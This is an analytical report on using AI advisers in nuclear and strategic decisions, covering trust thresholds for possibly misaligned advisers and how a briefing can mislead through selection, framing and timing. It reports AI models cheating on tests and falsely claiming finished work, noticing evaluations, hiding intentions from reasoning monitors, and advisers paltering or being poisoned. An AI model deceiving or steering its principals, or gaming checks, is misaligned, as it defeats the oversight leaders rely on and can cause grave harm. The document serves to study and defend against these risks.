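*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, avoids much of this problem. It argues that AI is useful for mapping the possible routes to escalation rather than predicting which one a war will take. Human staff examine a handful of scenarios, while AI could examine millions. Finding a route that nobody had considered is useful even without a reliable estimate of its probability, and officials can judge for themselves whether each step is plausible.

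Such a map would still reflect the tendencies of the models used to make it. Payne's models never made a concession, so a map based on their games would include no route in which one side concedes. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended with concessions when the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Planners could ask specifically for routes that end in a concession by either side, or have human diplomats add them.

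### More time or less

The argument for using AI in responding to a nuclear attack is mainly that it could save time. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* points out that a US president might have only a handful of minutes to respond, which is too short for staff to work out a new option, such as one that spares certain targets. If the president proposed an option himself, an AI tool might estimate its military effects and civilian deaths quickly enough for him to consider it. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on a debate between two experts in military command over the related idea of using AI to process intelligence about a possible attack faster, leaving the president more time to think.

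In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue the reverse, that today's AI could speed up the exchange of hostile moves, overwhelm leaders with information and worsen the blind spots in human thinking.

Whether AI gives a leader more time to decide in a crisis depends largely on whether her rival speeds up too. Suppose the rival needs 24 hours to move its troops into place, and her staff need 10 hours to prepare her options, which leaves her 14 hours to decide. If AI prepares the options in one hour, she has 23. But if the rival also uses AI and moves its troops in 12 hours, she has only 11, three fewer than before either side used AI.

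Leaders can lose valuable deliberation when they decide faster. Payne notes that Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings during the Cuban missile crisis. Many favoured an air strike at first, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade only after days of argument. An AI adviser that had produced a well-written case for the air strike on the first morning might have shortened that argument. A government could guard against this by using the hours it saves for deliberation, but it would have to commit to this before the crisis, when nobody is pressing for an answer.

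### Maven and the strike on Minab

The US military has used AI to speed up decisions in a real war. Its Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses AI to help find targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, an army unit of twenty people using it matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US commanders reportedly used Maven to get in minutes information that had once taken hours or days.

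Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

AI's role in the strike is disputed. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

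These accounts don't necessarily conflict. If the military's records were out of date, they could have misled a human analyst as easily as a machine, and the software could have worked as its makers intended. Whether officers relied on it too much depends on what it showed them, which warnings they saw and how long they spent on the target, which only the military's own records could establish.

The pace of the campaign left little time for checking. Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day for one hour each would have required 42 officers on duty at all times. With a tenth of that staff, each target would have received about six minutes of review. At that speed, a human can formally approve every strike but has no real chance to find an error in an old record.

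Choosing targets is a narrower job than advising a president, and an officer can often check a target against recent pictures. If a military can't publicly establish within nine months what AI contributed to one strike, it would probably find it much harder to do so for a president's decision to go to war.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea are not on their list. The ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI*, with two former US officials, treats the understanding between Washington and Beijing as only a starting point.

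States' promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons barely address advice from AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) describes a meeting at which experts noted that states had not agreed what human control means in practice. The participants also knew of no process for judging proposals to give AI a larger role. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* divides nuclear command into five functions: managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing forces. A state could keep AI out of the decision itself and still let it write the plans and interpret the warnings that its leader relies on.

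Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, and that better AI could change how they verify information and present it to leaders. Peters recounts that General Anthony Cotton, who then led US nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decisions but keep it subordinate to humans.

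States may also have reasons to weaken their promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, because a threat is easier to believe if the leader who made it can no longer back down. Horowitz (2026) expects states to be more tempted to automate their nuclear response if they doubt their forces would survive a first strike. Submarines and mobile missiles that are hard to destroy may therefore do more to prevent automation than a pledge to keep humans in charge.

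An article in War on the Rocks proposes a numerical limit on the risk of an accidental launch, modelled on the regulation of civil nuclear power. Unlike the pledges, this would also cover errors that pass through a human decision-maker. A state could not rely on experience alone to prove that it met the limit, because showing with 95% confidence that the risk was below one in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without an accidental launch. It would instead have to estimate how often each part of the system fails and combine the estimates, as engineers do for reactors. That is much harder when one part is an AI model that may answer the same question differently each time.

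## How much trust an adviser must earn

People can check most of the work they give to AI before they rely on it. For example, if the two states in the laboratory treaty want a program that compares each side's declared machines with its purchase records, an AI can write it and officials can test it on last year's lists, for which they know the answers. If it miscounts, they lose an afternoon and ask for a corrected version.

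Suppose one of the governments asks its AI adviser whether to sign the treaty. The adviser recommends rejecting it because the rival will cheat within three years. The officials have no test they can run to check this prediction, and their own specialists disagree. If the government takes the advice, nobody will learn whether the rival would have cheated. The new factory will open as planned. If the rival then buys more machines, the adviser will appear to have been right, even if the rejection caused the purchases.

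### The argument from checkability and stakes

The case for demanding unusual trust from a strategic adviser has four premises:

1. People can't reliably tell good strategic advice from bad by examining it.
2. Feedback comes late or never.
3. Some errors are very costly and irreversible.
4. One such error can outweigh many good recommendations.

A government therefore needs good reason to trust the adviser's aims as well as its skill before acting on its advice.

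*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" as those that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge badly. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus. In crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, experts agree on what counts as success. The paper is about AI that does safety research, but advice on a treaty also fits the definition, because it requires a judgement about a foreign government's intentions, and most of the political experts whom Tetlock tested were poor at predictions of that sort.

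Officials can still check parts of the advice against what they know, but Fudenberg and Liang (2025) argue in *Friend or Foe* that a misaligned AI can pass such checks. If a hospital knows that 40% of its patients need a treatment, an AI can match this figure by recommending treatment for 40% of them, even if it picks the wrong patients. Similarly, an adviser could warn of attacks about as often as they occur, but in the wrong crises.

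Officials can later score any forecasts in the advice, but they may never discover a mistake in the recommendation itself. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science has mostly recovered from bad judgement because researchers can try again. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to drop the idea. A government can't repeat a crisis to see whether different advice would have worked better.

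Some strategic advice concerns choices that can be reversed. A government can send back an ambassador or lift a tariff, and many treaties allow members to withdraw. The argument applies only to advice on choices that can't be undone, such as launching an air strike or passing up a treaty that may no longer be possible once the factory has opened. Such advice is probably a small part of a strategic adviser's work by volume.

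A few rare, large decisions can still outweigh all the others. Suppose good advice benefits a state by 1 unit on each of 200 ordinary decisions, and a mistaken war harms it by 1,000. If the adviser gets all 200 right but recommends the war, the state ends up 800 worse off than it would be without the adviser. But an adviser that prevents such a war leaves the state 1,000 better off, so the high stakes are not a reason to avoid advice on these decisions. The government needs to know how likely the adviser is to get them right, and its average performance is weak evidence of that.

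An adviser needs more than skill to earn trust. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability. Making an unreliable system more capable usually makes it work better, but a more capable misaligned system may just be better at doing the wrong thing. In one experiment, people trained a robot arm to grasp objects by judging its attempts through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. Developers who train an adviser on officials' approval could similarly get analysis that only looks rigorous.

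The essay *How do we more safely defer to AIs* mostly sets aside the danger that an AI secretly works against its users. It still concludes that people could safely hand over strategy only to an AI that has good judgement in areas with little or no feedback and does its best on work that is hard to check.

### The trust region

How much trust is enough depends on the decision. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) works this out for a simple case. A leader has to make a choice under uncertainty, and her adviser has information she lacks. With probability α, the adviser is aligned and truthfully reports what it believes. Otherwise it is misaligned and may report anything. The leader knows α but not which kind of adviser she has. She wants the rule for using its reports that gives the best average result if a misaligned adviser does her as much harm as it can.

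Dworczak and Smolin prove that the leader's best rule always uses a *trust region*, a range of reported beliefs that she takes at face value and combines with her own information in the usual way. When a report falls outside the region, she acts as if the adviser had reported the closest belief on its edge, meaning the one she would lose least by acting on if the report were true.

For example, suppose a leader must decide what share of her forces to put on alert. Ideally she would alert all of them if a threat is real and none if it isn't, and the harm grows with the square of the gap between her choice and the ideal. Before she hears from the adviser, she thinks the threat is as likely as not. An honest adviser's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. Dworczak and Smolin's formula then gives these trust regions:

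| Chance that the adviser is aligned | Reports she takes at face value | How she treats a report of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | None | As 50%, her own starting estimate |
| 60% | 45% to 55% | As 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% | As 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% | As 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% | As 92% |

If she took reports of 99% at face value, a misaligned adviser would report 99% whenever the threat was probably false, and she would make the largest possible mistake. Treating any report above 76% as 76% limits the damage. When α is 90%, about four in five of the reports above 76% come from an aligned adviser, whose estimates in that range average 88%. The rest come from a misaligned adviser whose true estimates average 25%. She sets the cap at 76% because that is the average over both groups.

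When only two states of the world are possible, such as a real threat or a false one, the probability α that the adviser is aligned must exceed one half for its advice to be useful. At exactly one half, if a misaligned adviser would always report the opposite of the truth, a report is as likely to be false as true and gives the government no information.

A misaligned adviser finds it harder to make its reports worthless when there are more possible explanations. In the outbreak near the rival's laboratory, suppose the leader considers five explanations equally likely: a natural outbreak, an accident, a weapons test, a deliberate attack and a false rumour. An aligned adviser that knows the truth names the right one. A misaligned adviser could make the reports worthless only if the leader were as likely to hear each of the four wrong explanations as the right one, which is impossible if α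 is above one fifth. If α is 40%, the adviser is more likely to be misaligned than aligned, but the explanation it names is right at least 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a guess.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that the minimum α lies between one half and one divided by the number of possibilities, depending on what the adviser knows. But the leader can use a barely trusted adviser only if she has a suitable range of choices. For example, she can use an explanation that is 40% likely to be right to decide where to send investigators first. If she can only strike or wait and has no information of her own, α must again exceed one half, usually by a lot.

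### Strike or wait

Suppose a leader must choose whether to strike or wait, and the threat she faces is real with probability 0.1. She loses 1 if she strikes when the threat isn't real or waits when it is. If she ignores her adviser, she waits, and her expected loss is 0.1. Now suppose the adviser knows whether the threat is real and is aligned with probability α. If she obeys it, she loses nothing when it is aligned and 1 when it is misaligned, because a misaligned adviser always recommends the wrong action. Her expected loss from obeying is therefore 1 − α, so obeying is better only if α exceeds 0.9.

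The threshold depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If the leader always struck, her expected harm would be the harm of a mistaken strike multiplied by the chance that striking is a mistake. The expected harm of always waiting is calculated the same way. The threshold is the larger of these two results divided by their sum.

| Cost of a wrong strike | Cost of a wrong wait | What she does without advice | α needed before obeying pays |
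|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Waits | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | Waits | 0.90 |
| 1 | 3 | Waits | 0.75 |
| 1 | 9 | Either | 0.50 |
| 1 | 20 | Strikes | 0.69 |
| 1 | 100 | Strikes | 0.92 |

An adviser needs the least trust to sway a leader who can't decide on her own, and the most to talk her out of a choice that her own information strongly supports.

Higher stakes don't raise the threshold by themselves. If both losses in the example were a thousand times larger, α would still have to exceed 0.9. But a leader who overestimated α would lose a thousand times as much, so she should spend more on finding out what it is. An adviser's good record on small matters can also make α look higher than it is on large ones.

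These figures assume that an aligned adviser is always right. If it is right only 95% of the time, the threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.94. If it is right 90% of the time, obeying it is never better than waiting, which is also right 90% of the time.

The worst-case assumption also raises the threshold, though how much depends on what the misaligned adviser would really do:

| What a misaligned adviser does | α needed before obeying pays |
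|---|---|
| Always recommends the wrong action | 0.90 |
| Always recommends a strike | 0.89 |
| Recommends the wrong action one time in five | 0.50 |
| Flatters the leader by recommending what she already planned | Anything above 0 |

In the example, an adviser biased towards force is nearly as dangerous as a hostile one, because most of the threats are false. An adviser that flatters her leaves her no worse off than having no adviser, since she would have waited anyway. In practice, flattery could also make her more confident in a bad plan, but the example leaves this out.

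Dworczak and Smolin assume α is known, but nobody knows it for any real model. They nonetheless conclude that anyone who relies on AI for important decisions should decide in advance which outputs to act on directly, and send the extreme ones for further tests, a second reading or explicit human approval. In radiology, for example, doctors would treat a near-certain AI diagnosis as strong evidence but still look for confirmation.

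### Human advisers are hard to check too

Governments have always relied on advisers whose loyalty they couldn't prove. Ana Montes, a senior Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba until her arrest in 2001. A memo that recommends rejecting a treaty is no easier to check when a person wrote it, and the 0.9 threshold would apply to that person too. A government that refused AI advice for this reason would have the same reason to refuse all advice.

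But governments have more grounds for trusting people than AI models. They know roughly what motivates people, can look into decades of a person's past and can send someone who betrays them to prison. Apollo Research notes that US agencies continuously vet cleared staff and monitor activity on classified networks, and suggests that AI models could currently pose a greater security risk than people because no equivalent programme covers them.

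People also go wrong separately. If ten human advisers each had an independent 1% chance of being disloyal, the chance that most of them were would be about one in five billion. But if ten ministries consult copies of one model that has the same 1% chance of being disloyal, the chance that most of their advisers are disloyal is still 1%.

AI's mistakes may be harder to find as well. Bowkis and colleagues note that training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI also makes mistakes that people are unlikely to make. For example, an AI researcher might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. And AI can write far more than people have time to review.

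In AI's favour, a government can test a model in ways that no minister would accept, such as presenting the same crisis a thousand times with the countries' names swapped and recording every answer. These tests are less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, indicated more than 80% of the time in some misalignment tests that it might be in a test, up from under 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more.

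This comparison supports adding an AI adviser to the human ones. It is a much weaker argument for replacing them, because the government would then lose the protection of having advisers who are unlikely to all be disloyal or mistaken at the same time.

### Failures without malice

Most observed AI failures don't look like plots. In spring 2026, according to developers' figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests for impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. These models were apparently trying to look successful, not to harm anyone. A rule designed for a hostile adviser may therefore lead a government to reject a lot of good advice. Suppose α is 0.8 and a misaligned adviser is wrong one time in five. The leader's average loss would be 0.04 if she obeyed the adviser and 0.1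 if she ignored it, but under the worst-case rule she would ignore it.

Training on human approval weakens this objection, because it can lead even an adviser with no hostile aims to make errors that its reviewers tend not to notice. A hostile adviser would make such errors on purpose, but unlike the non-hostile one, it would also save them for the moments when they do the most damage. Governments could reasonably apply the worst-case rule to irreversible choices and a more relaxed rule to the rest.

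### Advice that adds options

A leader can benefit from an adviser without obeying it. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note, proposes that AI should act as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". When the stakes are high, it should ask whether the user has considered enough options, needs more information or should involve other people. In one test case, the head of an AI company must decide whether to pause development after his safety team finds worrying signs in a new model. A good adviser would suggest a 90-day pause with set conditions, or a call to rival companies to find out whether they are as close to the same capabilities as rumoured. The models that Forethought tried mostly gave detailed advice on the question as he asked it, and rarely challenged how he was making the decision.

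An extra option can greatly reduce the trust a leader needs in her adviser. In the strike example, suppose she can also send a team to find out within a day whether the threat is real, and that the delay carries a loss of 0.2. She waits if the adviser reports no threat and sends the team if it reports one. A misaligned adviser can still hide a real threat or waste the team's time, but it can no longer talk her into a mistaken strike. Using its advice this way is worthwhile if α exceeds 0.69, compared with 0.9 when she can only strike or wait. If the loss from delay is only 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.5.

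However, an adviser that lists the options also decides what to leave off the list. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that military AI already shapes what commanders see by determining "which data are viable and valuable" and presenting courses of action. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion, and that they may take its advice despite doubts about the system. An AI is therefore safer when it adds options to a list that humans have already written than when it writes the list itself.

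### What refusal costs

The US Department of War (2026) argued against waiting for trust in a military strategy memorandum of 9 January, telling its commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department wants AI agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. The memorandum lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use, and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

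Rivals' use of AI lowers the threshold. Suppose that a leader who decides without AI loses an extra 0.1 in every crisis because the rival's staff work faster. Ignoring the adviser then means losing 0.2 instead of 0.1, so obeying it is better if α exceeds 0.8. But if the adviser is as likely to be misaligned as aligned, obeying it is justified only if the loss from being slower is at least 0.4, four times what the leader loses by waiting without advice. Much of the speed also comes from work that officials can check, such as translating documents and searching records, and a state can use AI for that work without letting it choose strategy. A rival that obeys an untested adviser runs the same risk that the adviser is misaligned.

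The 30-day deadline makes α harder to estimate. At ten resolved forecasts a week, a new model would have about 43 results by then, enough to reveal only very large errors. CNAS accepts the department's urgency but expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI, giving the advantage to the country that can rely on its systems.

*How do we more safely defer to AIs* also expects that avoiding reliance on AI for more and more decisions will become increasingly uncompetitive. It suggests people could rely on AI fully for some tasks while doing others themselves. For example, if an AI were safe to rely on for everything except strategic choices, people could keep making those until a later system was good enough.

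### What defence and safety bodies ask for

In a June 2026 memorandum, Apollo Research proposes treating models like employees with security clearances. Under US policy, an insider threat is someone with authorised access who could use it to harm national security, "wittingly or unwittingly", so a model can fit the definition whether or not it intends anything. Tests should be adversarial and match the conditions in which an agency will use the model, and monitoring should block misaligned actions as well as report them. Agencies should also add controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past both.

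Agencies would also define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, as they do for people with clearances. Apollo Research acknowledges that misbehaviour in laboratory tests doesn't show that a model will act the same way once deployed.

An earlier memorandum, Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), deals more directly with strategy. It argues that the government should give models more control over strategic decisions only if they meet set standards of reliability and remain under human control. Trials would start with unclassified, low-stakes work and move gradually to higher stakes, and any worrying behaviour would send the model back for closer inspection. Agencies would set the pass marks before seeing the results and could write acceptable failure rates into contracts.

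CNAS wants agencies to hire people who understand alignment research and to build test environments that closely resemble real national security systems. It recommends exercises in which a team plays a misaligned model with access to email or code and looks for ways to do harm undetected. It suggests that agencies consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that a flaw in one model doesn't affect every system and the models can check each other. It also wants agencies to support outside evaluators and methods that let developers prove how they trained a model without revealing trade secrets.

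It warns about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Monitors can sometimes catch such a model planning to deceive. If agencies penalised developers whose models showed bad intentions in this text, developers might train the models to hide the intentions instead of removing them.

Others want checks from outside the executive branch. *Conflict of Interest*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposes that Congress set up an independent team to test whether government models are loyal to the law above any official, and report the results to Congress. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends using the defence and intelligence bills that have to pass each year to set rules for the most sensitive government uses. Annett and Giordano want military doctrine to spell out how AI may shape decisions while commanders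 remain accountable for them.

How far a test raises α depends on how often it would catch a misaligned model. Suppose officials are 80% confident that a model is aligned, and a test would catch a misaligned model half the time. If the model passes, their confidence should rise to 89%, just short of what the leader needed in the strike example. Passing a second, equally good and independent test would raise it to 94%. If a misaligned model could recognise both tests and behave well in them, passing would leave their confidence at 80%.

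## How an adviser can mislead without stating a falsehood

Officials who test an AI adviser mostly look for wrong answers. But a briefing with no wrong answers can still lead a government into a mistake it would have avoided if it had seen all the facts.

*Misdirection* means steering a decision away from the principal's interests, whether by falsehood, selection, framing or timing. Several other faults can do similar damage.

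| Fault | What the adviser does | Example from the outbreak near the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Gets something wrong, in no particular direction | Misreads the date on a hospital report |
| Bias | Gets things wrong in the same direction each time | Rates any illness in the rival's country as more suspicious than the same illness elsewhere |
| Sycophancy | Tells the leader what she wants to hear, at the cost of accuracy | Plays up a weapons test because she already suspects one |
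| Lying | States something that its own information contradicts | Reports troop movements that never happened |
| Misdirection | Steers her towards a choice that is bad for her country | Leaves out a burst pipe at the laboratory so that she accuses the rival |

Over many briefings, an adviser's random errors tend to cancel out. A bias doesn't, but a government can measure it on routine cases and allow for it. Misdirection is harder to measure because an adviser may do it only when a decision is important. An adviser can misdirect through lies or flattery, but a single record can expose a lie. Misleading with true statements, which researchers call *paltering*, is safer for the adviser.

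### Two versions of one briefing

Suppose the head of government must decide by this evening whether to accuse the rival of causing the outbreak. The adviser could write either of these briefings.

| Part of the briefing | Version that favours waiting | Version that favours accusing |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | A pipe burst at the laboratory on Monday. Flu is spreading in two nearby towns. | The army runs the laboratory. It cancelled all staff leave on Tuesday. |
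| Order of options | Call the rival's health minister; ask for samples; accuse the rival | Put forces on alert; accuse the rival; wait |
| Wording of the risk | "There is a 90% chance that nobody released anything on purpose." | "There is a one-in-ten chance of a deliberate release." |
| Default | "Unless you decide otherwise, we will review this at noon tomorrow." | "Unless you object, the foreign ministry will publish its statement at 8 p.m." |
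| Timing | Arrives at 9 a.m., noting that test results are due at 10 p.m. | Arrives at 7.15 p.m., with the same note on the second page |

All the facts in both versions could be true on the same day. The defaults differ only because whoever drafts the briefing can propose the default.

An adviser can probably mislead most through its choice of facts. Suppose it has ten relevant facts, five that each double the odds that the outbreak came from a weapons test and five that each halve them. If the leader starts at 10% and sees all ten, she ends at 10%. If she sees only the five incriminating facts, she ends at 78%. Adding two of the reassuring facts makes the briefing look more balanced but still leaves her at 47%. To find out what the adviser left out, she would have to go back to the 400 reports it summarised.

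The order of the options changes what looks moderate. A public accusation seems moderate when listed between a military alert and doing nothing, but drastic when listed after two private approaches. The second version also omits the call to the health minister, which a busy leader may not think of herself.

Wording can greatly change which option people choose. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described one programme as certain to save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, 22% preferred it.

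A default takes effect if the leader is too busy to object, which is more likely when the briefing arrives late. In the version that favours accusing, she has 45 minutes to read the briefing, and the ministry publishes its statement two hours before the test results arrive. The adviser mentioned the results, so nobody can say it hid them.

Each of these five choices might sway her only slightly. But if each multiplied the odds that she accuses the rival by 1.5, the probability would rise from 10% to 46%.

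Every briefing involves selecting and ordering material, because someone has to decide which of 400 reports fit on two pages. Human staff make the same decisions every day, often with a preferred outcome in mind. Nobody can therefore infer an adviser's aims merely from the fact that it selected and ordered its material.

### Three sources of a misleading briefing

An adviser might mislead to pursue its own ends. For example, a misaligned model might gain if the two governments stopped talking, because their next treaty would have let inspectors into the data centres where it runs. It could provoke a quarrel by not mentioning the burst pipe.

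An adviser trained to please its readers could leave out the same fact for a different reason. Perhaps the leader told her staff that morning that she didn't believe in accidents, and the adviser had earned better ratings during training for briefings that matched its readers' views.

An outsider could also have tampered with the adviser. A third state that would profit from the quarrel might have poisoned the model's training data, planted misleading instructions in a document it reads, or paid an employee to change its settings. Changing the instructions alone might be enough. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told four leading models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people in 88% to 97% of conversations. GPT-5.2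 did so in only 21% and usually argued against the theory. Developers can therefore build models that resist such instructions.

All three advisers could write the same briefing word for word, and so could an honest one that judged the burst pipe unimportant. The leader can't tell from the text why the pipe was left out, and if she asked, each of them could reply that pipes burst all the time. Their behaviour would differ only in other circumstances. If she had said that morning that she suspected an accident, the adviser trained to please would have opened with the pipe, while the one working for a third state would still have left it out. She can't make that comparison from a single briefing.

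### How well AI persuades

Costello and colleagues also tested whether a model can mislead people while trying to keep to the truth. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. When it argued for the theory without restrictions, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points. About 6% of its factual claims were still false, but belief also rose by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. The model seems to have raised belief by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

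The accuracy rule removed almost two-thirds of the effect, partly because the model sometimes stopped supporting the conspiracy theory as it listed the facts. It did not noticeably weaken arguments against conspiracy theories. But nearly all the theories were false, so there were few accurate facts to support them. An accuracy rule might achieve less in a real crisis, where intelligence often contains plenty of true evidence for a wrong conclusion.

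*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a person, without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

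| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

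The AI's advantage appears to come from writing more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much opinions changed, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much it had made up.

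This suggests that an adviser is less persuasive in a two-page briefing than in an evening of questions. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that conversation was more persuasive than a single written message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

People may also resist a machine less than a person. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many believed that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. Suspicion can make people harder to persuade, but a leader can't suspect an aim that she has no reason to imagine. In *Perceived Political Bias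 in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), GPT-4.1 argued for the consensus view of academic economists and persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased.

There is good reason to doubt that these results carry over to politics. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use persuasive AI, yet finds no evidence of its effects outside experiments. One likely reason is that campaigns struggle to get 14 minutes of anyone's attention, whereas an adviser in a leader's office already has the leader's attention.

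In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. A selective briefing looks like persuasion because the leader can inspect every reason in it, but she can't inspect the reasons it leaves out.

### Slow misdirection

An adviser with years of access could slant many small answers until the leader came to see the rival differently, perhaps without winning any single argument. The best test of this idea so far suggests it works poorly.

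Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

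If leaders responded in the same way, covert argument would change about one decision in a hundred, which is too little to be worth much risk of discovery. Even so, a small effect could add up if one model advised many offices for years. The eight-week experiment also leaves several things untested:

- The chatbot argued only when the topic arose naturally, which may not have been often. A leader might ask her adviser about the same rival every morning.
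- Participants already had opinions about the policy. A leader who asks whether a laboratory is under repair may have no opinion and no other quick source.
- The chatbot argued for a view. A covert adviser could leave out facts instead, and the person would have nothing to argue with.
- Participants had no particular reason to trust the chatbot's judgement, whereas a leader's adviser might have years of good forecasts behind it.

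The effect of open conversation is less reassuring, because a leader expects her adviser to argue openly for a course of action and often asks it to. A misaligned adviser could therefore use this stronger method without arousing suspicion, as long as it concealed why it preferred that course. The effect would not have to last, either. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline is a serious limitation in an election campaign, but a leader who must decide by 8 p.m. only has to stay persuaded until then.

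### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which someone acts on a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. A leader who never asks about the pipe because it isn't in the briefing makes an error of omission.

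In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the aircraft-identification test that Kahn and colleagues later gave to West Point cadets. The advice participants received was right or wrong at random.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers on an AI's advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to overconfidence that comes with a little knowledge and fades with more. People also changed their answers more often when the task was harder, and less often if they had done well during practice. A leader who uses a chatbot daily but knows little about how developers train it may be close to the group that changed its answers most often.

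In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Horowitz thinks automation bias may become less common as people gain experience with AI. The cadets were about half as likely as similar members of the public to follow wrong advice, which is some evidence for this, though their military training may also explain the difference.

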